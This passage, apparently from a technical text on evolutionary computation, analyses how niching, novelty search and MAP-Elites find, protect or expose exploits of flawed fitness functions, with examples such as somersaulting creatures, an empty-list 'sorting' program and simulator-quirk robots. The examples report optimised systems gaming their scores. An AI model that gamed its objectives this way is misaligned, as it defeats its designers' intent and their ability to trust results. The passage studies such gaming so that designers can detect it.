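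The ranking can also reverse. Sudholt compares TwoMax with Balance, whose rules change during the run and whose score leads most candidates into high-scoring traps away from the best solution. Deterministic crowding fails on Balance because every lineage is likely to fall into a trap independently. Combining sharing with crowding succeeds in about half of all runs and can get stuck forever in the others. The best method is the ban on duplicate scores, which did badly on TwoMax. A large enough population soon holds one string for every score available inside the traps, and the remaining strings can then evolve towards the best solution. If the traps were exploits, the ban would limit how many places in the population they could take, but a legitimate solution would still need a score that no exploit had.

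### Does niching save the honest solution?

Niching might protect against exploits by preserving a lineage that solves the task as intended until the designer can choose it. This works only if such a lineage exists, the distance measure separates it from the exploits, and the designer can tell the two apart at the end.

An honest lineage may never arise. When GenProg returned an empty list instead of a sorted one, there may have been no correct repair in the population to protect. Deterministic crowding depends especially on its starting population. If 1 in 1,000 random candidates leads to honest jumping, a population of 110 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. An honest jumper that appeared later would have to descend from another design, and it couldn't replace a somersaulting parent.

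Fitness sharing gives newcomers a better chance because it rewards rarity. Among 109 somersaulters with a shared score of 0.92 each, a lone newcomer needs a score of about 1 to get more than one copy on average. A half-finished jumper could therefore gain a place even after the exploit had filled the population, though it would almost certainly lose in an ordinary tournament.

The distance measure is a harder problem. Suppose the honest jumper and the somersaulter have similar bodies, so their similarity, sh, is 0.5 instead of zero. A lone honest jumper among 109 somersaulters then has a shared score of 10/55.5 = 0.18, while each somersaulter has 0.91, and the honest design dies out. In a large population, it can survive only if the similarity is below the ratio of the scores, here 0.1. Sharing therefore protects the honest design less when the exploit resembles it more closely, and a higher-scoring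 exploit must differ more for the honest design to survive.

Clearing and speciation can also fail to protect an honest solution that is similar to an exploit. If a higher-scoring exploit is within σ of the best honest solution, clearing sets the honest solution's score to zero. In NEAT, changing one connection strength might turn a jumper into a somersaulter without moving it to a new species, and the honest jumper could then be among the low scorers that don't breed.

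Making σ smaller is risky. Somersaulters with poles of different lengths might then count as 20 separate groups, each with a total of 100, and the honest jumpers' expected number would fall from 10 to about 0.55. Sareni and Krähenbühl call the choice of σ the major flaw of fitness sharing, because it requires knowing how far apart the peaks are, and using a single value assumes that they are about equally spaced. A designer who hasn't yet discovered the loophole is unlikely to know how far apart the peaks are or whether they are equally spaced. Measuring behaviour instead of genomes can help, but only if the measured features differ between the exploit and the honest solution.

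Finally, keeping an honest solution in the population doesn't help if the program returns only the highest scorer, which in the example is still a somersaulter. A designer who watched 20 random creatures from the final population would find at least one honest jumper 88% of the time, while watching the best creature of each group would take only two viewings. Niching helps here by reducing the number of candidates to inspect, but Krcah would still have had to watch them.

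Changing the score is often more direct. In a harder version of the pole-balancing task, a network could succeed by jerking the cart back and forth so that the poles wiggled, without working out how fast they were moving. Stanley and Miikkulainen used a fitness function that Gruau and colleagues had designed to penalise the wiggling, rather than relying on speciation to preserve the networks that did work out the speeds.

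### Sheltering weak exploits

Niching protects an exploit in the same way. Suppose creatures that jump as intended score 10, and a clumsy somersaulter appears that scores 2. One more mutation, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each offspring, would raise the score to 100.

Under proportionate selection, the clumsy somersaulter averages 0.2 copies in the next generation, and its line soon dies out. It averages about a quarter of an offspring in total, so the chance that its line ever produces the successful version is about 1 in 4,000. Under fitness sharing, it averages 110 × 2/12, or about 18, copies in every generation, and the chance that at least one becomes the successful version within 100 generations is about 84%. Under deterministic crowding, it keeps a single place and has one offspring per generation, so the chance over the same period is about 10%.

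The same arithmetic applies if the clumsy design is an honest jumper and the established one is an exploit. Sharing then gives real jumping an 84% chance of developing instead of 1 in 4,000. Niching tends to help whichever solution needs more time to develop. Many exploits, like the empty list, need very little, so niching mainly helps the honest solutions competing with them. When an exploit requires several changes that are useless or harmful on their own, niching is more likely to help it cross the fitness valley.

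These methods also differ in whether they push a population to look for new peaks or only help it keep the ones it has found. If all the starting candidates are on the honest peak and mutation rarely leads off it, deterministic crowding tends to leave them there. Sharing and clearing drive some of them away, as they do on TwoMax, and may lead them to a loophole that an ordinary search would have missed.

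Speciation doesn't prevent exploits in practice. The game NERO, in which players train teams of robots, uses a real-time version of NEAT. Lehman and colleagues report that during the game's development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that exploited a bug in the game engine and let them walk up walls instead of around them. Nobody ran the same game without speciation, so it is unclear whether speciation made the wiggle more or less likely. Krcah's thesis, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), extends NEAT's speciation to the bodies of virtual creatures and reports much better performance on every task tested. The thesis compares fitness scores, which would also improve if speciation helped creatures develop exploits.

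In the version of TwoMax that Friedrich and colleagues used in 2009, the all-ones string scores slightly higher than the all-zeros string. A population without niching reaches the higher peak about half the time, by chance. With deterministic crowding and ten lineages, at least one lineage reaches it 99.9% of the time. If the higher peak is the exploit and the designer builds the top scorer, crowding raises the chance of delivering an exploit from about 50% to 99.9%. If the higher peak is the intended solution, crowding lowers that chance from about 50% to 0.1%.

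## Novelty search and quality-diversity search

Niching methods limit which candidates compete, but most still select for high scores. Novelty search leaves the score out of selection and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Quality-diversity search uses the score again, but mainly to compare candidates that behave alike. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008 to address deception, which is a different problem from a loophole.

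### Deception and loopholes

A fitness function is deceptive if following it leads the search away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare this to a Chinese finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart doesn't free them. To escape, you first have to push them together, which seems to trap them more firmly.

Their main example is a robot in a maze whose score is 300 minus its final distance from the exit. A robot stuck in a dead end 40 units from the exit scores 260, while one that has turned back and started along the real route might be 150 units away and score 150, so selection favours the stuck robot. But the score still ranks the solution correctly, because a robot that reaches the exit gets the maximum of 300 and has done what the designer wanted.

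*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) describes a case from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by picking the ones they like. Users evolved a picture of a skull in 74 generations without a set target. An automated search that rewarded resemblance to that picture failed to reproduce it in 20 runs of 30,000 generations each, apparently because the pictures that lead to the skull don't look much like a skull.

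A search that exploits a loophole reaches a high score but not the goal. GenProg evolved a program that passed every sorting test by returning an empty list, so a better search could only have found a perfect score sooner. So although more exploration is a sensible response to deception, it may make a loophole easier to find.

A fitness function can be both exploitable and deceptive. Suppose a two-legged robot is scored by how far it travels. It can exploit this measure by throwing itself forward, covering 1.5 metres without walking. The measure is also deceptive, because a robot that is just beginning to move its legs rhythmically might fall after half a metre, so selection discards it in favour of the lunge. Good walking might cover ten metres, so it would outscore the lunge if the search found it. Krcah's somersaulters are a harder problem, because they outscore real jumpers even when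 the search has found both.

### How novelty search works

The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, the few measured features by which the search judges whether two candidates behave differently. In the maze, it is the robot's final position. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Run each new candidate and record its behaviour descriptor.
2. Measure the distance from that descriptor to those of the current population and of an archive of past candidates.
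3. Average the distances to the k nearest neighbours. This average is the candidate's novelty.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
5. Choose the most novel candidates as parents and mutate them to produce new ones.

In symbols, the novelty of candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μ_k)]

where μ₁ to μ_k are its k nearest neighbours.

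For example, if k = 2 and earlier robots stopped at 10, 11, 13 and 40 along a straight corridor, a new robot that stops at 12 is one unit from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1. A robot that stops at 60 is 20 units from one neighbour and 47 from the next, so its novelty is 33.5. If the archive later contains robots that stopped at 59, 60 and 62, another robot that stops at 60 has a novelty of only 0.5.

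The archive keeps a region unrewarding even after the population has moved elsewhere. Fitness sharing has no such memory.

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, used k = 15 and an archive threshold that started at 3. They lowered the threshold by 5% if no candidate entered the archive in 2,500 evaluations, and raised it by 20% if more than four did. Every candidate also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its novelty.

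### The maze and biped experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on two enclosed mazes. The medium maze had dead ends close to the exit, and in the hard one, robots had to pass through areas with much lower scores. NEAT evolved the neural network that steered each robot. The network took input from six wall sensors and four sensors for the direction of the exit. A robot solved the maze if it stopped within five units of the exit.

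They compared selection for fitness, for novelty and at random, with 40 runs of up to 250,000 evaluations for each method on each maze.

| Selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Novelty search took about 18,000 evaluations on average to solve the medium maze, while fitness-based search took about 56,000. On the hard maze, selecting for fitness was no better than selecting at random. The fitness runs also used NEAT's speciation, so limiting competition between different networks wasn't enough to overcome the deceptive fitness function.

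Lehman and Stanley's 2011 experiment with two-legged robots had no fixed standard of success, so Lehman and Stanley compared how far the robots walked. Each robot had 15 simulated seconds to walk, and its trial ended early if it fell. The fitness score was the square of the distance travelled. The behaviour descriptor recorded the robot's position once per second.

| Result over 50 runs | Fitness | Novelty |
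|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 2.88 m | 4.04 m |
| Best distance | 6.8 m | 13.7 m |
| Runs that found a rhythmic gait | Less than 60% | 80% |

In more than 40% of the fitness runs, the search settled on a gait of fewer than four steps. If we count such gaits as exploits because the designer would reject them as not really walking, novelty search roughly halved the share of runs that ended in an exploit. This is evidence in favour of novelty search, but these exploits scored lower than proper walking, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an exploit scores higher.

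### Local competition

Novelty search can also produce a lot of useless variety. In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (2011), Lehman and Stanley used Krcah's program to evolve moving creatures and described each one by its height, mass and number of active joints. When they selected for novelty in these features, typical runs produced creatures with many different body shapes, but none that moved effectively.

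They therefore added a second objective, a local competition score. It counts how many of a creature's 15 nearest neighbours in body shape travel less far than it does. Suppose a heavy, crab-like creature travels 30 metres and beats six of its neighbours, while a tall, thin hopper travels three metres and beats 12. The hopper has the better local score because the algorithm compares each creature's distance only with those of its neighbours.

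The algorithm then compares creatures across the whole population on both novelty and local score. One creature dominates another if it is no worse on every objective and better on at least one. A creature with a novelty of 5 and a local score of 12 dominates one with 4 and 12. It doesn't dominate a creature with 9 and 3, which is more novel, so the algorithm may keep both. Lehman and Stanley also rewarded genetic diversity as a third objective.

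The study compared four methods over 15 runs each, with 1,000 creatures and 500 generations per run. Combining novelty with ordinary, global competition produced the fastest creatures. Combining novelty with local competition roughly matched fitness alone on top speed and novelty alone on the range of body shapes covered. It also came closest to the best known performance for each kind of body. A typical run ended with worm-like creatures, one-legged hoppers and quadrupeds in the same population.

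Like niching methods, local competition would protect a genuine jumper only if its body differed enough from the somersaulters' bodies. If it competed against somersaulters of similar build, its local score could fall to zero.

### MAP-Elites, with a small grid filled by hand

Novelty search with local competition was an early quality-diversity algorithm. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) defines the aim of quality-diversity search as finding the highest-scoring solution for every possible value of the behaviour descriptor. The search produces a collection, often of several thousand solutions, from which the user can choose.

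Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, point out that the novelty archive in the original version of local competition kept the first solution found of each type, even if the search later found a better one. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simpler algorithm, MAP-Elites, in which the archive is also the population and improves throughout the run.

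MAP-Elites divides the possible values of the behaviour descriptor into a grid of cells. It generates some random candidates and puts each into the cell that matches its behaviour. After that, it repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random and mutates the elite there, the solution that currently holds the cell. It then scores the offspring and finds the offspring's own cell, which may be different from the parent's. The replacement rule is:

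- if the cell is empty, store the offspring;
- if the offspring scores higher than the elite in that cell, replace the elite;
- otherwise, discard the offspring.

Suppose we run this algorithm on Krcah's jumping task, using his lowest-block score. The grid has three heights (short, medium and tall) and two masses (light and heavy). The scores, in centimetres, are invented.

| Step | Parent | New creature | Score | Result |
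|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (random) | Short, light | 2 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | None (random) | Short, heavy | 1 | Fills an empty cell |
| 3 | Short, light | Short, light | 4 | Replaces the 2 |
| 4 | Short, light | Short, light | 3 | Discarded |
| 5 | Short, heavy | Medium, heavy | 0.5 | Fills an empty cell |
| 6 | Medium, heavy | Tall, heavy somersaulter | 60 | Fills an empty cell |
| 7 | Short, light | Short, light | 7 | Replaces the 4 |
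| 8 | Tall, heavy | Medium, heavy somersaulter | 40 | Replaces the 0.5 |

The grid now looks like this:

| | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Tall | Empty | 60 (somersaulter) |
| Medium | Empty | 40 (somersaulter) |
| Short | 7 | 1 |

The somersaulter that scores 60 can't displace the honest jumper that scores 7, because they occupy different cells. Each of the four elites has a 25% chance of being the next parent. Under fitness-proportionate selection, the top somersaulter would have a 56% chance and the honest jumper about 6%.

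But the exploit has already spread to a second cell. It can take over any cell where a somersaulting descendant outscores the elite, including the short jumpers' cells if a short somersaulter appears. The first somersaulter was the offspring of the medium, heavy creature from step 5. That parent had the lowest score, and an ordinary search would probably have discarded it, but MAP-Elites kept it because its cell was empty. As with fitness sharing, an honest design can benefit in the same way.

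Novelty search would treat these creatures differently because it doesn't use the score to choose parents. The somersaulters would have extra offspring only while their heights and masses were unusual. MAP-Elites also chooses parents without using the score, but it uses the score to determine which creature survives in each cell.

### Does dropping the objective prevent gaming?

Since novelty search ignores the score, it might seem immune to gaming. The argument runs as follows:

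1. Only selection on the score amplifies exploits, meaning that it gives them more offspring than other candidates.
2. Novelty search doesn't select on the score.
3. Therefore, novelty search doesn't amplify exploits.

When selection is based on score, copies of a top-scoring exploit can quickly fill the population. Under novelty search, identical copies of an exploit soon reduce each other's novelty. With k = 15 nearest neighbours, a copy's novelty is zero once 15 others behave exactly the same way.

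Selection for novelty also amplifies some candidates, and a glitch is often highly novel, so the first premise is false. Lehman and Stanley's biped experiment described each robot's behaviour by its squared distance from the starting point along each axis, then compared robots by squaring the differences between these values. Suppose most robots stop after one metre, a good walker reaches ten metres, and a simulator error flings another robot 100 metres. Counting only where they finish, the walker differs from the ordinary robots by (100 − 1)² = 9,801. The flung robot differs from them by (10,000 − 1)², or about 100 million, which makes it about 10,000 times as novel as the walker.

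This advantage fades as the archive fills with similar behaviours, but that may take a long time because an error that can fling a robot in any direction at any speed can make it stop in a huge number of new places. Similarly, robots in an unwalled version of the maze could keep reaching new places by wandering outside.

The second premise is literally true, but the behaviour descriptor usually comes from the same flawed simulator as the score. A novelty search that recorded the final positions of Sims's twitching swimmers would have counted their false movement as real. Sometimes the score can even be calculated from the descriptor. In the maze, for example, the score is the robot's distance from the exit, which depends on its final position.

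Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would be about how many offspring exploits have. A designer usually cares more about which solution the search returns, and some test still has to pick it. In the maze experiment, Lehman and Stanley checked whether each robot had reached the exit, and in the biped experiment they judged each run by the robot that travelled farthest.

The version of novelty search in Segal and Sipper's (2022) *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* picks parents for novelty, but in each generation it also retests the five highest scorers, reports the best one and copies it into the next generation. Retesting helps remove candidates that scored well by luck, but it doesn't remove an exploit that works every time.

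A long run may well find a rare exploit that scores higher than any legitimate solution can. If the designer builds the top scorer from the whole run, they will build that exploit, even if it never had any offspring.

### Visiting an exploit without refining it

A defender of novelty search could reply that the search may visit an exploit but won't refine it. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search has no bias towards improving a solution once it has found one. Segal and Sipper explain that in their maze, after one robot reaches the exit, others that stop there are no longer novel, so the search does little to favour one that gets there slightly faster.

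This reply is strong when an exploit needs a lot of refinement. If a clumsy somersaulter scores 2 and an ordinary jumper scores 10, a search that doesn't refine the somersaulter will return the jumper. But novelty search also leaves intended solutions unrefined, so it helps only if the exploit needs more refinement than they do. It would not help against an exploit like GenProg's empty list, which needed no refinement.

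Novelty search can also refine an exploit by accident if performing better counts as behaving differently. For example, a robot flung 110 metres counts as novel when the previous record is 100 metres.

Designers who want well-tuned solutions often reintroduce the score. Lehman and Stanley suggest taking the most promising results from novelty search and optimising them with an objective function. If "most promising" means highest-scoring, this would refine the exploits that novelty search had found but not optimised.

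Segal and Sipper combine the two kinds of selection in one run. Their algorithm starts by breeding 75% of the offspring from novel parents and the rest from high-scoring ones. It lowers the novelty share by ten percentage points whenever the best score improves on the previous generation's, and raises it by ten whenever it doesn't. In their deceptive maze, this lets the search escape the obstacle and then improve its route. If the fitness function had a loophole, selection for novelty could find an exploit and selection for score could then refine it. After eight improvements in a row, every offspring would come from high-scoring parents.

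MAP-Elites keeps the highest scorer in each cell, so it refines exploits. Mouret and Clune saw this when they evolved soft robots made of small cubes and mapped them by how much of the available space they filled and how much of it was stiff, bone-like material. A narrow strip of the map with unusually high scores contained upright sheets one cube thick, which moved faster than thicker creatures because of some quirk in the simulator. The algorithm had found good versions of these sheets ranging from pure muscle to mostly bone.

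A person can do the selecting instead of a fitness score. Woolley and Stanley let a user watch the robots in Lehman and Stanley's mazes and pick the promising ones, with short bursts of novelty search to supply new candidates. This solved the mazes with three to four times fewer evaluations than novelty search alone. Woolley and Stanley did not measure exploits, but a user who saw a robot reach the goal by passing through a wall could refuse to breed from it, whereas a test of its final position would count it as a success. The user would lose this advantage after choosing the system's "optimise" option, which returns selection to a fitness function.

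## How the choice of behaviour descriptor reveals or hides exploits

A behaviour descriptor maps every candidate to a few numbers, such as a creature's height and mass, so many candidates share the same values. Mouret and Clune evolved their soft robots in a space of 10 × 10 × 10 small cubes, each either empty or made of one of four materials, which gives 5^1000, or about 10^699, possible designs. Their grid had 16,384 cells, so each cell covered an average of about 10^695 designs, of which MAP-Elites keeps only one.

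Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, use the word conflation for cases where clearly different behaviours have similar descriptors. Conflation matters for exploits because MAP-Elites compares scores only within a cell. Three things can happen to an exploit:

- It lands in cells that no honest solution reaches. It then sits in the archive beside the honest solutions, and its score may look odd next to theirs.
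- It lands in the same cells as honest solutions and replaces them by scoring higher. The map then shows a good score in a place where the designer expected one.
- Its descriptor lies outside the grid. The program either discards it, so that no trace remains, or stores it in the nearest edge cell, where it competes with whatever belongs there.

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) uses a rule that keeps the solution already in a cell when a new one has the same score. If the score has a maximum, as GenProg's did, an honest solution that reaches it first therefore stays in its cell.

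Conflation has a different effect in novelty search, which doesn't compare fitness scores. An exploit with the same descriptor as common honest behaviours gets a low novelty score, so it has few offspring. A coarse descriptor still hides the exploit, but doesn't help it take over.

### Krcah's creatures under two descriptors

Suppose a designer runs MAP-Elites on Krcah's jumping task with the lowest-block score and describes each creature by its height and mass. Genuine jumpers are about 15 cm tall, and a typical somersaulter might be 100 cm tall. If the height axis runs to 150 cm in steps of 10 cm, the two never share a cell. Scores are around 7 cm in the rows for short creatures and perhaps ten times that in the rows for tall ones, and anyone who watches one creature from each group will see that the tall one somersaults instead of jumping.

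This works only as long as no tall creature actually jumps. If one does, a somersaulter of similar height and mass will replace it. The axis also has to be long enough. A designer who expects creatures of about 15 cm might end the axis at 50 cm, which would leave the 100 cm somersaulter without a cell. The map would still include somersaulters of 40 cm but would miss the most conspicuous ones.

The time a creature spends with all its parts off the ground can fail to separate somersaulters from honest jumpers, even though it looks like a better descriptor because it is about jumping. An honest jump of height h lasts 2√(2h/g), where g is 9.81 m/s², so a 7 cm jump lasts 0.24 seconds. Suppose that a somersaulter's foot leaves the ground as soon as the creature begins to topple, and that its heavy head falls freely. It stays off the ground until the head lands, which takes √(2H/g) for a fall of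 height H. The two times are equal when H = 4h, so a somersaulter whose head falls 28 cm shares a cell with the honest 7 cm jumper. If its foot swings up to about the height where its head started, it scores about 28.

| Time off the ground | Honest jumper's score | Somersaulter's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1 cm | 5 cm |
| 0.2 s | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| 0.3 s | 11 cm | 44 cm |
| 0.4 s | 20 cm | 78 cm |

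The somersaulter scores about four times as high as the real jumpers in every cell, so it replaces them across the whole map. The remaining scores look normal because they rise with the square of the time, as they would for real jumps. To detect the exploit, a designer would have to notice that the scores are four times too high.

Neither descriptor is better in general, because their effects are reversed for the motionless tower, which exploited Krcah's original centre-of-gravity score. With time off the ground as the descriptor, the tower gets its own cell at zero seconds, where a high "jump" is plainly wrong. With height and mass, it competes with creatures of the same height, and a 40 cm creature that jumps 3 cm beats a 40 cm tower by 23 to 20. The tower therefore loses its advantage within the cell, unless the cell is very wide.

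Using height and time together as the descriptor would help separate the somersaulters from creatures that actually jump. The jumpers would then share a cell with the somersaulters only if they jumped about a quarter of their own height. But the search would have many more cells to fill.

### The soft-robot sheets

The upright sheets in Mouret and Clune's soft-robot experiment, which benefited from a simulator quirk, are a real example of an exploit that had its own cells in the map. The robots were made of stiff bone, soft tissue and two kinds of muscle that contracted alternately, and they were scored on the distance they covered in ten simulated seconds. In an earlier study of the same task, Clune and others had tried many settings to get evolution to use bone, but it rarely did. Mouret and Clune therefore made the share of bone one axis of their map and the amount of filled space the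 other, with 128 steps on each.

Over most of the map, robots with more bone were slower. Robots that filled about three-quarters of the space ranged from a fast two-legged one that resembled a rabbit to a slow one with a heavy shell like a turtle's. The sheets formed a long, thin island of high scores where robots filled only about 7% of the space. A sheet is an exploit if somebody means to build the robot, though it is a fair answer if the goal is only to move in the simulator.

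The sheets had a region to themselves because a sheet one cube thick contains at most 100 of the 1,000 cubes, which puts every sheet in the lowest tenth of the "filled" axis. The sheets varied widely in their share of bone, so if that had been the only axis, they could have replaced thick robots along much of it and would not have formed a separate island.

Mouret and Clune write that traditional optimisation might take hundreds or thousands of runs to reveal this region, whereas it was obvious in each MAP-Elites map. Their comparison runs couldn't test this estimate. If 1 in 500 traditional runs ended on a sheet, seven runs would all miss the sheets about 99% of the time.

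The descriptor didn't reveal the island by itself. One comparison method also rewarded robots for differing in bone and filled space, but it explored much less of the map. MAP-Elites covered significantly more of the map than either comparison method, though its best robot wasn't significantly faster than theirs. This is weak evidence that the best robots were equally fast, because only seven runs of ordinary evolution, five of the version with a diversity reward and eight of MAP-Elites had finished. Mouret and Clune called the data preliminary and planned to redo every experiment.

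### Descriptors that the designer doesn't choose

Adding features to a descriptor reduces conflation, but it can also lead the search to explore useless behaviours. Gomes and colleagues evolved controllers for five robots that had to share one charging station. Their simple descriptor recorded how many robots survived and their average energy, and a longer one added average speed and distance from the station. One good strategy was to charge, move a short way off and wait almost motionless. This strategy was less common with the simple descriptor, which ignored speed. But the longer descriptor led to significantly lower best scores over 30 runs. Novelty search could keep producing new combinations of speed and distance while the robots ran out of energy, and in almost all the regions it explored, at most one robot survived.

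Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021), in *Agent Spaces*, object that a hand-chosen descriptor makes the results of novelty search depend on the beliefs of whoever chose it. This is a serious problem with exploits, because a designer who hasn't thought of a loophole has no reason to measure the feature that would expose it.

One alternative is to derive the descriptor from a formal description of the task. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, list the groups of objects in a task, such as robots, a gate and walls, along with their changeable properties. A program calculates the size of each group, the average state of its members, how spread out they are and how far they are from other groups. It records the average and final value of each feature, plus the length of the trial. On three tasks, this gave descriptors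 of 21 to 27 numbers, while the hand-chosen ones had four.

The program can also give more weight to features that help predict fitness. With this weighting, the derived descriptors scored slightly lower than the hand-chosen ones on two of the three tasks, but the best controllers looked no different. Weighting by fitness could help to expose an exploit. Under Krcah's centre-of-gravity score, for example, body height would predict fitness well, so if height were on the list of features, the descriptor would place towers far from short jumpers.

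Another option is to learn the descriptor from raw data. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) describes AURORA, which trains a neural network to compress each robot's sensor data into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the data, and uses those numbers as the descriptor. AURORA retrains the network on the archive at increasing intervals during the search and recalculates every descriptor each time.

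In one test, a six-legged robot moved for three seconds, and AURORA received a picture taken from above at the end. AURORA covered nearly as many final positions as a hand-chosen descriptor that recorded the robot's final position, and when AURORA's descriptor had more than two numbers, it also found a wider range of body orientations. In some runs, the robot rolled onto its back. With a descriptor based on position, an overturned robot and an upright one count as the same if they stop in the same place, so only the higher scorer is likely to survive, whereas the picture can distinguish them. Rolling over wasn't an exploit of the score, which rewarded the right final heading, but many exploits would differ from honest solutions in a similar way.

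In *AutoQD*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) base the descriptor on which situations a robot gets into and what it does in them. Their program turns this information into 100 numbers, then finds the few directions in which the archive varies most, giving high scorers more weight. They compared the method with hand-chosen descriptors and a version of AURORA on six simulated bodies. The table shows the sum of the best scores from each cell of a grid based on the hand-chosen descriptor, averaged over three runs and divided by 10,000.

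| Body | AutoQD | Hand-chosen | AURORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4 | 182.6 | 5.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 | 24.9 | 11.4 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 | 11.4 | 7.7 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

AURORA does much worse here than in Grillotti and Cully's tests, perhaps because this version used only the robot's last state. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) also reports that AURORA lost very little performance compared with MAP-Elites. None of these totals separates exploits from legitimate solutions, because an exploit that fills a cell raises the total as much as a legitimate solution with the same score.

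An automatic descriptor also has blind spots, although nobody chose them. On HalfCheetah, AutoQD found many different but slow ways of sliding forward through slight joint movements. On Walker2d, it concentrated on the feet and missed gaits that lift the whole leg.

Language models can write descriptors too. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) prompts a model to pick four moments in a simulation, such as the first contact between a gripper and an object, and to write code that extracts information at those moments. If a moment never occurs, the code returns nothing. For example, if a bug lets a robot move an object without touching it, there is no first contact, so the descriptor has a missing value. The exploit then has no cell unless the program has a rule for missing values.

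### Novelty search against random sampling in robot swarms

Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023), in *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, tested how much the representation matters. They simulated swarms of 24 robots, each with a sensor that registers only whether another robot is straight ahead. Every swarm mixed two types of controller. The researchers evaluated 5,000 swarms generated by novelty search and, for comparison, 5,000 drawn at random. They then sorted each collection into 20 clusters, looked at the swarm nearest the centre of each cluster and counted the distinct behaviours.

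They used three kinds of descriptor: five hand-chosen features such as average speed and scatter, a network trained on pictures of swarms, and ResNet18, which was trained to classify ordinary images. The table averages their results over three clustering methods and over versions with and without information about the two robot types.

| Descriptor | Distinct behaviours, novelty search | Distinct behaviours, random sampling | Uninteresting picks, novelty search | Uninteresting picks, random sampling |
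|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen features | 8.2 | 6.6 | 35% | 34% |
| Network trained on swarms | 7.2 | 7.1 | 48% | 34% |
| ResNet18 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 66% | 27% |

Novelty search was better with the hand-chosen features, about equal with the swarm-trained network and clearly worse with ResNet18. Mattson and colleagues suggest that with ResNet18 it spent its time on swarms that the network represented differently but that a person would see as just disorder. Each result comes from only three runs, and the researchers themselves judged what was interesting.

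The clustering also lost many behaviours. When a person instead looked at the three most novel swarms in each of 50 generations, novelty search yielded about 17 distinct behaviours, while 150 random swarms yielded about 12. In the same way, an exploit might have a distinctive descriptor and a place in the archive but not be among the 20 examples that somebody watches.

### Does a learned descriptor register a glitch or absorb it?

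A learned descriptor can register a glitch only if the data contain a trace of it. AURORA's picture from above shows whether a robot is lying on its back at the end of a trial, but not whether it briefly sank through the floor and came back. Robots flung out of the frame would all look alike, because each picture would show only empty ground. AutoQD also records actions, so it might separate Feldt's aircraft brakes, which exploited an overflow by applying enormous force, from brakes that stopped the plane equally well without the overflow.

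The trace also has to be large or common enough to affect what the descriptor measures. Suppose the program keeps the directions in which the archive varies most, and an ordinary feature has a variance of 1. If a fraction p of the archive has a glitch that shifts some other feature by a, that feature has a variance of

p(1 − p)a²

In an archive of 5,000, one robot with a shift of 10 adds a variance of 0.02, so the descriptor will probably miss the glitch and place the robot among robots that don't have it. If 50 robots have it, the variance is about 1, and the glitch may get its own axis. A single robot with a shift of 100 adds a variance of 2. AURORA's network isn't limited to straight directions, but it also gains little from reconstructing a small, rare glitch.

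A search can instead favour unusual behaviours. Grillotti and Cully chose parents whose data the network reconstructed worst. This sped up exploration at first, but coverage later fell with the six-legged robot. They suspect that outliers filled the archive and harmed the network's training. Under this rule, a glitch that is hard to reconstruct would have many offspring until the network learned to represent it.

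AutoQD weights solutions by score, which gives high-scoring exploits much more influence over its axes. It rescales scores to run from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best and uses them as weights, with a minimum weight of 1/m for an archive of m solutions. Suppose one exploit among 1,000 solutions scores so far above the rest that the others all get the minimum weight. Its share of the total weight is 1/(1 + 999/1,000), or about half, so the main axis will point from the legitimate solutions towards the exploit. But AutoQD sets the range of each axis from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the archive, without weights, and its grid extends only slightly further. A lone exploit could therefore determine the direction of an axis but lie beyond the end of it.

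If exploits become common, the range stretches to include them, and the axes increasingly describe differences between exploits. Legitimate solutions then crowd into fewer cells. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis warn of a similar problem with simple strategies such as staying upright, which could produce many variations on standing still. On Walker2d, however, turning the weighting off made no significant difference over eight runs.

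A learned descriptor is probably more likely than a hand-chosen one to separate an exploit that nobody anticipated, provided that the exploit leaves a strong trace or scores very well. This is an inference from how the methods work, because nobody in these studies counted exploits. A learned descriptor can also make it harder to recognise what has been separated, because its axes have no names. The soft-robot island was easy to interpret because the axes were bone and filled space.

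Designers can use more than one descriptor. Grillotti and Cully sorted finished archives by features that the search hadn't used, including body orientation. A designer could likewise take a map of Krcah's creatures based on time off the ground and re-sort it by height. The somersaulters would then appear as tall, but the real jumpers they had replaced would still be missing. To recover those, the program has to save every candidate it tests, as Mouret and Clune did for their comparison methods in another experiment, and build the second map from that record.

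## Unintended gaits and simulator exploits in robot archives

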